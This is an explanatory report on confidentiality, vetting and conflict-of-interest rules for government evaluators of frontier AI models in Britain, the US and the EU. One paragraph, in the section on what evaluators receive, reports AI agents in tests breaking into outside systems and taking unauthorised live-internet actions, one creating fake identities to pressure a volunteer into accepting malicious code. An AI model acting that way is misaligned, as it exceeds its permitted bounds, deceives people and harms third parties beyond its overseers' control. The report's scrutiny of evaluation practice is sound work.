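# Confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules for government staff who test frontier AI models

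## Which governments test unreleased AI models, and what their staff are given

Government evaluators are the public employees, secondees (staff on loan from another employer) and outside advisers who test AI models for a state. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and often start testing one weeks before its developer releases it. Confidentiality rules limit what evaluators may do with non-public information they learn through the job. Conflict-of-interest rules limit what they may own, which companies' models they may test, and how soon they may go to work for one of those companies.

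Governments wrote most of these rules for other officials, long before testing AI models was a job. The testing offices that now apply them are new, most have no legal power over the companies whose models they test, and they recruit from those companies.

### The testing offices

The British government founded the first of these testing offices in November 2023, building on its earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The office is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, states that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions and will not certify any system as safe. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

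Its American counterpart has had three names in three years. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its agreements with developers predate the last change, so CAISI is the clearer name for the whole period.

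CAISI tests models under access agreements, the contracts or memoranda in which a developer lets a government test its model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, promising access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements continued under updated terms, leaving five developers with agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

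The US centre does this on about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. That figure comes from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also described a recent request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report worry about political pressure on findings, which rules about an individual's shares or job offers do not address.

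NIST lists joint tests by the two offices, including one before a model's release. A developer's secrets may therefore reach evaluators in two countries, who work under different laws.

The EU AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Unlike the other two, it has statutory authority. It is less clear that the Office tests unreleased models, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market.

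### Executive Order 14409

Since June 2026 the United States has had another channel for testing, centred on the intelligence agencies. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to reports cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which largely settled the dispute in favour of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency responsible for electronic spying and for protecting classified networks.

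The process runs roughly as follows:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
- The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses it and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, among them the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but the decision is the director's.
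- A developer can ask for this determination while the model is still under development.
- If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks calling the shorter period a "game changer" for developers who did not want to delay their releases. In the same article, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a company cannot refuse the label, even though it can decline to hand over its model, and cannot see or contest the benchmark used to assign it.

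Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for money, so the proposal is partly a conflict-of-interest rule for institutions.

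Outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement protects secrets. The White House finished the detailed framework, which is supposed to contain the confidentiality terms, by its August deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is also classified. Only participating companies can see the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions about it that outsiders could not answer. The White House did tell developers that the programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

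NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, and evaluators from across government can join its tests. An American evaluator may therefore answer to the Commerce Department, the NSA or another agency, and the rules on secrecy and outside interests can differ by agency.

The NSA is also a customer. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has a stake in it that an agency that only tests models would not have, even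 if its staff are scrupulous.

### What is voluntary and what a law can compel

No British law requires developers to show UK AISI their unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time it had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the episode may have been a single decision rather than a policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex as saying that an institute that depends on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

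The American position is less clear. Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority. De Mooy (2026) largely agrees in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, but says the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

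The government has shown it can take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were unavailable for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied, and released the model broadly in July.

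The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from this that the programme is voluntary in name only. The group is a political opponent of the administration, but its chronology is not in dispute. Export controls restrict where a model may go and do not require a company to open it to evaluators. But a developer that has seen a rival lose its product for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate, regardless of the order's terms.

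Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the access it needs to do so, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the UK, and formally in the US, developers choose whether to let government evaluators test their models. This matters for the staff rules because a developer can withhold its next model if it expects its secrets to reach a competitor, or expects a competitor's former employee to give the model a biased evaluation.

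### What evaluators receive

"Access" covers several different things, and the damage from a leak depends on which of them an evaluator holds.

The most limited form of access is a remote connection. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator sends it questions or tasks and records the answers. A leak of this information mostly hurts the developer, since competitors learn what the next model can do and when it is coming. Investors can also lose money if someone trades on the information before it is public. A stolen login is worse, because it lets an outsider use the model itself until the developer notices.

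According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The versions released to customers are trained to refuse dangerous requests and have filters to catch what gets through, and these protections hide how much a model could help a determined attacker. The potential victims of an unsafeguarded model are members of the public, such as anyone whose computer it could help to break into.

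Testing can cause harm even without a leak. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, running with loosened safeguards in what should have been an isolated test, broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, Nextgov/FCW reported. One agent created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer rejected it.

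Evaluators may also receive internal documents. UK AISI describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged", and the Congressional Research Service expects developers in the new American programme to face probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack). Architecture and training data are trade secrets, so the developer bears the loss if they get out. If red-teaming results get out, they can help people misuse the model, because prompts that defeat its safeguards keep working until the developer fixes the problem.

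Developers share weights less often. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge or consent. However, CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, which would normally require the government to hold a copy of the model because classified networks are cut off from developers' servers. A leak would expose the developer's most expensive asset and could give a hostile state the model's full abilities, and nobody could recall the leaked copies.

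Finally, testing produces new secrets. An evaluator may discover that a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software. The people at risk are then the software's users, who are not party to the agreement between the developer and the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such material in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Three personal conflicts of interest

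An official has a conflict of interest when they have a private reason to prefer one outcome of their work over another, even if they never act on it. Three kinds matter most for evaluators.

The most familiar conflict of interest is financial. If an evaluator owns shares in a developer and finds a flaw that would delay the developer's next launch, reporting it could cost the evaluator money.

An evaluator's past job at an AI company can create a conflict of interest even after the evaluator has sold every share. Someone who spent years on a company's safety team may later have to judge safeguards that close friends designed. Loyalty may make the evaluator more lenient, or a grievance may make them harsher, and a rival developer may distrust the result in either case.

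A conflict of interest involving a possible future employer is harder to detect, because there may be no written record. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at an AI developer next year has a reason to soften critical findings about that developer now, even if the company has offered nothing.

These conflicts are common because few people can do the work. Getting a frontier model to show its full abilities takes practice with such models, and until recently hardly anyone outside the developers had that practice. The UK government acknowledged in its 2023 paper that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the top AI companies. As a result, some of UK AISI's leaders came from AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google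 DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In the United States, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, briefly directed CAISI in April 2026.

None of this is evidence that any of these people favoured a former employer, but a government that barred everyone with industry ties would lose many of the people who know how to run the tests. Staff also move from government to industry, because only a handful of companies can fully use a trained evaluator's skills, and those are the companies whose models the evaluator has been testing.

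### Drug reviewers and bank supervisors

Drug reviewers and bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Reviewers at agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration read a company's unpublished trial data and manufacturing methods before a medicine goes on sale. Supervisors at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England examine a bank's loans and internal controls, and may learn that it is in trouble before its depositors do. Both groups see information that could move a share price and can find well-paid work in the industries they oversee.

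The big difference is that drug reviewers and bank supervisors have statutory power to compel disclosure, while UK AISI and CAISI do not. A company that withholds required data from the Food and Drug Administration does not get its drug approved, and a bank cannot turn away an examiner because it objects to their former employer. Strict secrecy rules in drug review and bank supervision protect companies that must hand over their information. At UK AISI and CAISI, such rules also have to make companies willing to share it.

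AI evaluators' findings also have less formal effect than drug reviewers'. A drug reviewer's assessment directly informs the decision to approve or refuse a drug, while UK AISI has no say over releases and CAISI's agreements are voluntary. That could be a reason for lighter conflict-of-interest rules, but a fairly weak one in the United States since June 2026, when the government showed that it could keep a model from customers if it judged the security risk too high.

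## Vetting staff before they get access

Vetting checks who a new evaluator is and whether anyone could bribe, blackmail or persuade them to misuse what they see. Its depth varies a lot between posts, depending mainly on how much classified government information each involves. An unreleased model is usually a company's trade secret rather than classified information. In Britain, at least, someone can get a job testing frontier models without any security clearance.

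### The British levels

UK AISI uses the same vetting system as the rest of the civil service. The employer does the first check, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, handles the clearances above it. The government's guidance on clearance levels, *National security vetting* (2024), sets out what each involves:

| Level | What it gives access to | What it examines | Formal review |
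|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL information, the lowest classification | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material or sites of value to terrorists | Adds a security questionnaire, spent convictions, and the records of the employer and the Security Service (MI5) | After 10 years |
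| Security Check (SC) | SECRET, and TOP SECRET occasionally under supervision | Adds credit and financial history | After 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | TOP SECRET, frequently and without supervision | Adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | After 7 years |

Some contractors face earlier reviews, and a department can shorten the period for anyone.

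Applicants cannot start vetting on their own. The hiring department confirms that the post needs clearance and that it has done the baseline check. UKSV then sends the applicant a questionnaire and compares the answers with criminal, security and credit records, according to its guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024). The Developed Vetting interview usually takes about three hours. Employees can appeal against a refusal, first inside the department and then to an independent panel. Someone without a job offer cannot appeal and may never learn why they were refused.

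UKSV needs records to check, so applicants must normally have lived in Britain for some time. UK AISI's pages give different periods. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists two years or more for a Security Check and ten or more for Developed Vetting. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert lists five years for a Security Check and around ten for Developed Vetting. Its *Expression of Interest* for the same team lists five of the last ten years for Developed Vetting. A virologist who moved to London six years ago would meet the Developed Vetting requirement in the *Expression of Interest*, but probably not in the other two.

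UKSV's targets were to finish 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of new Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It missed them in 2022, and in April of that year it finished only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time. A recovery programme later brought new cases back within the agreed times, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

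UKSV's current performance is hard to judge. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, said that UKSV was meeting its targets but that publishing detailed figures could prejudice national security. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, does publish median times for each level, including 184 days for Positive Vetting, the slowest.

### What UK AISI asks of its evaluators

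UK AISI publishes no general rule that links clearance to what an evaluator can see. It says only that requirements vary by role and that some roles need no vetting. Its job adverts from the summer of 2026 are more specific:

- Scientists who evaluate biological models need a Security Check before appointment and must then go through Developed Vetting.
- Engineers who protect the institute's own systems need a Security Check, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*.
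- Researchers who attack the safeguards of frontier models need only the baseline check, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, though the institute strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check.

The vetting requirement for the red team is surprisingly light, given how useful the team's findings would be to an attacker. The baseline check does not cover an applicant's debts or involve the Security Service. The institute may add checks for particular projects, as any department can, but it has not published any such checks.

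### Suitability, public trust and clearance in the United States

An American agency first decides whether an applicant is suitable for federal employment, based on conduct such as crimes, past dismissals or lies on the application form. Some posts involve no classified information but would let a dishonest employee do serious harm. These "public trust" posts require a deeper background investigation.

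Clearance is a separate decision about access to classified information. Secret clearance covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave" damage. Much intelligence material is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which requires additional approval.

CAISI's requirements vary by team, as UK AISI's do. For a research scientist studying how AI systems perform in real workplaces, CAISI asked for a suitability check, a drug test and a financial disclosure form, and did not mention clearance. For a cyber evaluator, it would consider only people who already held Top Secret clearance with SCI access, because the work required "immediate access to classified intelligence". It set the same condition for the biologist leading its chemical and biological evaluations. The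 centre's careers page, NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, gives no clearance level for any team and, as of 30 September 2026, showed that no team was hiring.

Staff who test models in classified settings need security clearance mainly because the tests involve classified information. A hacking evaluation is more realistic if it draws on what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. Tasks built on that knowledge are classified, and the results may be too, since they show which attacks a model can carry out. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified from the start, so staff need clearance to run them even if the model contains no government secrets. The NSA also requires job applicants to take a polygraph test.

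### What vetting can and cannot find

American officials decide clearances under a single set of criteria, *SEAD 4* (2017), which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, lists thirteen headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, personal conduct and finances. British interviewers ask about similar subjects.

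Foreign ties matter if they could divide a person's allegiance or let someone abroad put pressure on them. These ties include business and property as well as relatives, according to wording quoted by FEDCAS (2019), a clearance advice service. Debt matters because a person who cannot pay is easier to bribe. Dishonesty alone can disqualify an applicant. UKSV warns that it may refuse or withdraw clearance if an applicant lies or withholds information, while embarrassing facts that the applicant admits rarely matter.

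Neither system decides by adding up points. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from the Pentagon agency that runs most federal background investigations, describes weighing favourable and unfavourable information together in a "whole-person" judgement.

These criteria are poorly suited to identifying the conflicts of interest that worry AI developers. Suppose an applicant has no debts and declares £500,000 of shares in a former employer, an AI company. A Developed Vetting officer will see the shares, because the review covers savings and investments, but they are lawful and look like a sign of financial stability. The officer is checking whether the applicant is open to pressure, and has little reason to ask whether they would test that company's next model too leniently.

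Vetting officers also assess loyalty, but they mean loyalty to the country, and they see five years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind simply as a good employment history. The American criteria cover outside activities, but only where the work conflicts with a person's security duties, which is much narrower than bias towards a former employer. A clean vetting result is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is impartial, and CAISI requires financial disclosure separately.

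### Need to know, and checks after hiring

Clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to see any particular item. Under Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that governs American clearances, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning their work requires that specific information. Britain applies the same principle.

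Under need-to-know access, a biologist testing Anthropic's next model would not be entitled to see its hacking results, or anything about OpenAI's. This may reassure developers more than clearance does, because it stops one evaluator from learning about every company's plans. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes rules on which evaluators see which models. The lack of published rules matters more at CAISI because, according to NIST, experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

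Both governments keep checking people after they start. American agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but have largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of official records alert security staff to new problems. The Performance Accountability Council oversees federal vetting reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* shows that these searches regularly turn up problems nobody had reported. The Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 3* also requires clearance holders to report certain changes in their lives, such as foreign travel and contacts.

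Britain relies more on scheduled "aftercare" checks and on staff reporting changes themselves. When the National Audit Office examined this system, UKSV had been missing its target for scheduled aftercare checks since the start of 2018–19. In 2022, UKSV also postponed most Developed Vetting renewals by a year to clear its backlog. An evaluator whose circumstances had changed for the worse could have kept their clearance for eight years without a full review.

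Insider-risk programmes look for signs of misuse by people who already have access. Executive Order 13587, signed in 2011, requires American agencies that use classified networks to have one, and the minimum standards include monitoring activity on those networks. That monitoring may not cover an evaluator who tests a model over an ordinary internet connection.

According to the White House, Executive Order 14409 calls for "insider-risk" requirements when developers hand over covered models. The detailed framework has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a developer may ask for the names of the people who will test its model.

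UK AISI has not published an insider-risk policy either. It is probably doing some work on insider risk, since its advert for security engineers mentions building tools to detect and respond to threats in model evaluations. Such tools matter because record checks can reveal an arrest or a new debt, but not that an evaluator described a test result to a former colleague.

### Delay

Getting Top Secret clearance for a new evaluator takes far longer than the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows. In 2026 the average for contractors was 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment website. The investigation took 97 of those days, and adjudication, the decision whether to grant clearance based on the findings, took 126. Even Secret clearance took 197 days.

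Those figures cover contractors in the defence vetting system, and CAISI's own employees may wait less time. Some may also start before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80% of newly vetted workers begin after a preliminary decision based on forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. That decision lets them into the building, but they could not run a classified test until they had access to classified information.

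The delay matters much less if the office already has enough cleared staff. When someone with a clearance moves to a new organisation at the same level or lower, the main vetting agency takes an average of one day to accept them. But no office can employ every kind of specialist. If a model showed unexpected ability in an obscure area of virology, the few people able to judge it might have no clearance, and the 30 days would run out long before they got one. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also block cleared staff from moving to a new programme.

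CAISI requires applicants for some posts to already hold a security clearance. This avoids the wait for a new one, but it mostly limits applicants to people from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, because few researchers at AI companies have needed a clearance. NIST was already hiring for the cyber post under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

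UK AISI sponsors people who have no clearance, so it can recruit more widely but must wait for them to be vetted. UKSV lets departments request priority for up to 3% of cases, which might cover a few urgent hires. Employers also lose candidates during the wait. The National Audit Office found that growing numbers of applicants were abandoning Developed Vetting because they had found other jobs, and AI researchers have plenty of other offers.

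### Foreign specialists

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors their visas, but security clearance requirements limit who can fill some roles. A foreign biologist who arrived three years ago could apply to the red team, but would normally have to wait two more years for the Security Check that the institute's biological evaluators need. An older advert from the AI Safety Institute reserved a senior post in biology and chemistry for British nationals. The 2026 advert for a similar team has no such rule, but the institute asks applicants whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Nationality may still count, because these countries share intelligence closely.

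CAISI requires American citizenship for all employees, including those whose jobs involve nothing classified. Federal hiring law helps explain this, since it generally reserves civil service posts for citizens. Clearance rules do not fully explain it. Executive Order 12968 even lets agencies with compelling reasons give foreign nationals with special expertise limited access to classified information.

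These limits have a security rationale, because a foreign government can threaten an evaluator's relatives and because vetting officers cannot easily check the background of someone who has lived abroad. The limits probably exclude more candidates in the United States, where many leading AI researchers are foreign nationals. Neither office publishes how many candidates it loses because of them.

### Background checks for drug reviewers and bank examiners

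Drug reviewers and bank examiners rarely need a security clearance, although they handle valuable secrets. In the United States, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration and examiners at federal banking agencies typically hold public-trust posts. Agencies have been enrolling people in these posts in continuous vetting since 2024. The regional Federal Reserve Banks, which are not ordinary federal agencies, do their own checks. Reviewers at the British medicines regulator are civil servants, so they need at least the baseline check, which is also the minimum for UK AISI's red team.

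Nationality rules elsewhere are often looser than CAISI's. The Food and Drug Administration can appoint some foreign scientists under special hiring authorities, and the Reserve Banks generally let citizens and certain permanent residents see confidential information about banks.

Public-trust checks are reasonable for evaluators who, like drug reviewers, see only trade secrets. They are less suitable for anyone who handles a model without safeguards or a working method for defeating safeguards, because foreign intelligence services and criminals have reason to approach those people.

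## Dealing with shares and options in AI companies

Researchers who leave an AI company for a government testing office often still own part of it. These companies pay staff partly in shares and partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Both usually vest over several years, so employees earn the right to keep them by staying.

If an evaluator holds shares or options in an AI company, the office can keep them away from any test that affects the holding (recusal), have them sell or give up the holding (divestment), or give them written permission to work on the test anyway (a waiver). American law sets out when each applies and makes it a crime to ignore the rules. Britain leaves most of the decision to the evaluator's department.

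### Section 208

The main American rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. It bars federal employees from working on a "particular matter" if they know they have a financial interest in it and the work will have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, explains these terms in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009).

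A particular matter is work focused on the interests of specific persons or of a small, identifiable group. One example in the regulations is a rule that applies only to meat-packing companies. A test of one company's model would count, and so would a safety standard written for the handful of frontier developers, but advice on how AI might affect the whole economy would not.

The ban applies to employees who take part "personally and substantially". Investigating, advising and recommending count, as does directly supervising someone who does these things, but peripheral help does not. In one official example, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of shares in a company under investigation can still tell the investigators how many people they may hire. By the same logic, a researcher who designs a hacking test takes part substantially, but a colleague who orders computers for it probably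 does not.

Under Section 208, an employee's interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general business partner, an organisation the employee serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating a job. If an evaluator's spouse works at Anthropic and owns its shares, those shares disqualify the evaluator from testing Anthropic's models. The spouse's salary alone usually would not, unless the test could affect the spouse's job or pay. Section 208 does not count the shares of parents, adult children or unmarried partners, though a separate impartiality rule may still require the evaluator to step aside.

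An effect is "direct" if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes later. An effect is not direct if it depends on speculation or on unrelated decisions. An effect is "predictable" if it is a real possibility, regardless of the amount.

Whether a voluntary model test meets this standard is debatable. CAISI cannot block a release, so an evaluator could argue that a test result is too loosely linked to the developer's share price. That argument has been much weaker since the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. A prudent ethics official would now assume that any pre-deployment test can affect the developer's value.

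Shares in a rival company are a harder problem, because a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The regulations give the example of an adviser who reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning shares in the company that makes the only similar drug. The adviser clearly has an interest in the outcome. Frontier AI has several competitors, so the benefit to any one of them is less certain. But an evaluator with a large stake in one developer might have to avoid testing its rivals' models too, which would leave very few models they could test.

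An employee who breaks section 208 can face a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they acted wilfully. The government can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation, or the amount the person was paid for the conduct if that was larger. Prosecutors do not have to show that the shares influenced the work, because taking part is itself the offence. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, counts two under this section in fiscal year 2026.

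### Small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics exempts holdings that it considers too small to affect an employee's work. For shares, the limits are:

- $15,000 in total, if the companies are parties to the matter. The developer of a model under test would normally be a party.
- $25,000 in total, if the matter affects the companies but they are not parties. Any exempt shares in the parties count towards this total.
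- $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies, for a matter such as a rule covering a whole industry.

Each total combines the holdings of the employee, their spouse and their minor children, so a couple who each own $8,000 of shares in a developer would be over the first limit. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised that limit from $5,000.

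The share exemptions cover only publicly traded companies, so an evaluator who owns even $500 of shares in an unlisted developer needs a waiver or must sell the shares before testing its models. This is partly a sensible precaution, since unlisted shares are hard to value.

Options have no exemption, even if the company is listed. According to *Public Financial Disclosure*, an older guide from the Office of Government Ethics, the conflict starts when the employer grants the option, even if it has not vested. The guide treats "phantom stock", a right to a payment that tracks the share price, in the same way. In both cases, the evaluator owns no shares but still gains if the company does well.

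Funds are much easier to keep than individual shares. Employees can own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, and most exchange-traded funds qualify for the same treatment. A fund that concentrates on one industry is exempt only up to $50,000, counting all the affected funds in that industry. So an evaluator could keep $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole American stock market, even though it would include Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. If they had $60,000 in a fund that bought only AI companies, they would need to get a waiver or sell part of the holding.

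A holding can also lose its exemption by rising in value. Once employees know that their shares are worth more than $15,000, they must stop work involving the company, sell the excess or get a waiver. The regulations suggest giving a broker a standing order to sell whenever the value passes the limit. This would be wise for AI shares, whose prices can change a lot during a few weeks of testing.

### What has changed now that Anthropic is listed

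Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, overtaking SpaceX's listing in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). SpaceX owns xAI.

Of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, OpenAI is the only one without listed shares or a listed parent company. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic as AI giants race* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the listing would wait until 2027, as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The listing is now expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of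 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic's stock market listing lets an evaluator keep up to $15,000 of its shares, or 180 shares at the offer price, and still test its models. Few former employees will benefit, because anyone who spent years at the company probably owns far more.

The listing matters more for them because it makes their shares easier to value and sell, but they may have to wait before selling. Dina reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. A former employee under the same restriction who joined CAISI the next day would have to stay away from Anthropic's models until they could sell the rest.

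Shares in other technology companies can cause a conflict too. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so their shareholders have a small indirect interest in how Anthropic's models perform in tests. An ethics official might consider that interest too remote to matter; otherwise, the $25,000 limit for companies that are not parties would probably apply. For a test of a Google DeepMind model, Alphabet shares would more likely fall under the $15,000 limit for parties.

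### Selling shares and deferring the tax

Selling the shares ends the disqualification under section 208. An employee can choose to sell, or the agency can order a sale if it finds a substantial conflict with the employee's duties. Federal ethics rules normally allow up to 90 days for an ordered sale, with more time in cases of unusual hardship. The employee must stay away from the affected work until the shares are sold.

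Ninety days may not be enough to sell shares in an unlisted company. Employees can often sell only when the company organises a sale or approves the buyer, so the company controls when a former employee is free to test its models.

Tax is another obstacle. Shares that an early employee received for almost nothing may now be worth millions, and nearly all of that is taxable gain. A certificate of divestiture lets the employee postpone the bill. The process has a strict order:

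1. The employee asks the agency's ethics office for a certificate, and the Office of Government Ethics decides whether to issue one.
2. The employee sells the shares after receiving it. Anyone who sells first loses the tax benefit.
3. Within 60 days of the sale, the employee puts the proceeds into US Treasury securities or approved diversified funds.
4. The employee pays the capital gains tax on the original shares when they eventually sell the replacement investments.

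Outside experts who join as "special Government employees", for up to 130 days a year, cannot get certificates, although section 208 applies to them. Certificates defer tax only on capital gains, and tax law treats part of the profit on many employee options as ordinary income. *Public Financial Disclosure* recommends that employees ask a tax adviser or the Internal Revenue Service how the rules apply to them.

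A former employer might offer to speed up vesting so that a departing researcher can exercise their options before joining the government. If the shares or options are worth more than $10,000, the acceleration will probably count as an "extraordinary payment", which bars the researcher from matters involving that company for two years. If the acceleration happens after the researcher has joined, it may break a separate law against private top-ups to federal salaries.

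The alternative to selling is a waiver, which the agency can grant if it decides that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. A waiver would be hard to justify for an evaluator with a fortune in one developer's shares, however useful their skills.

### British rules and Ian Hogarth's investments

British civil servants may invest freely unless their work requires restrictions. Under the Civil Service Management Code, which sets their conditions of service, they must declare any shares or business interests that their official position could help them advance, including any they know their spouse, partner or children hold. They must then follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing these interests. They must also stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their own investments.

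The code sets no cash limits and does not distinguish between listed and unlisted shares. This suits shares in AI start-ups, because a manager can look at the actual conflict instead of asking whether the shares trade on an exchange. But a researcher considering a job at UK AISI cannot tell from the code whether they would have to sell their shares, and the institute publishes no share limits for its evaluators. Breaking the code can lead to dismissal, but Britain has no offence equivalent to section 208.

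The clearest public example is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023 and stayed on when it became the institute. As chair, he came under a separate code for board members of public bodies, which requires them to declare interests, including those of close family, that conflict with their duties or might appear to. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out what he declared and what the department did about it.

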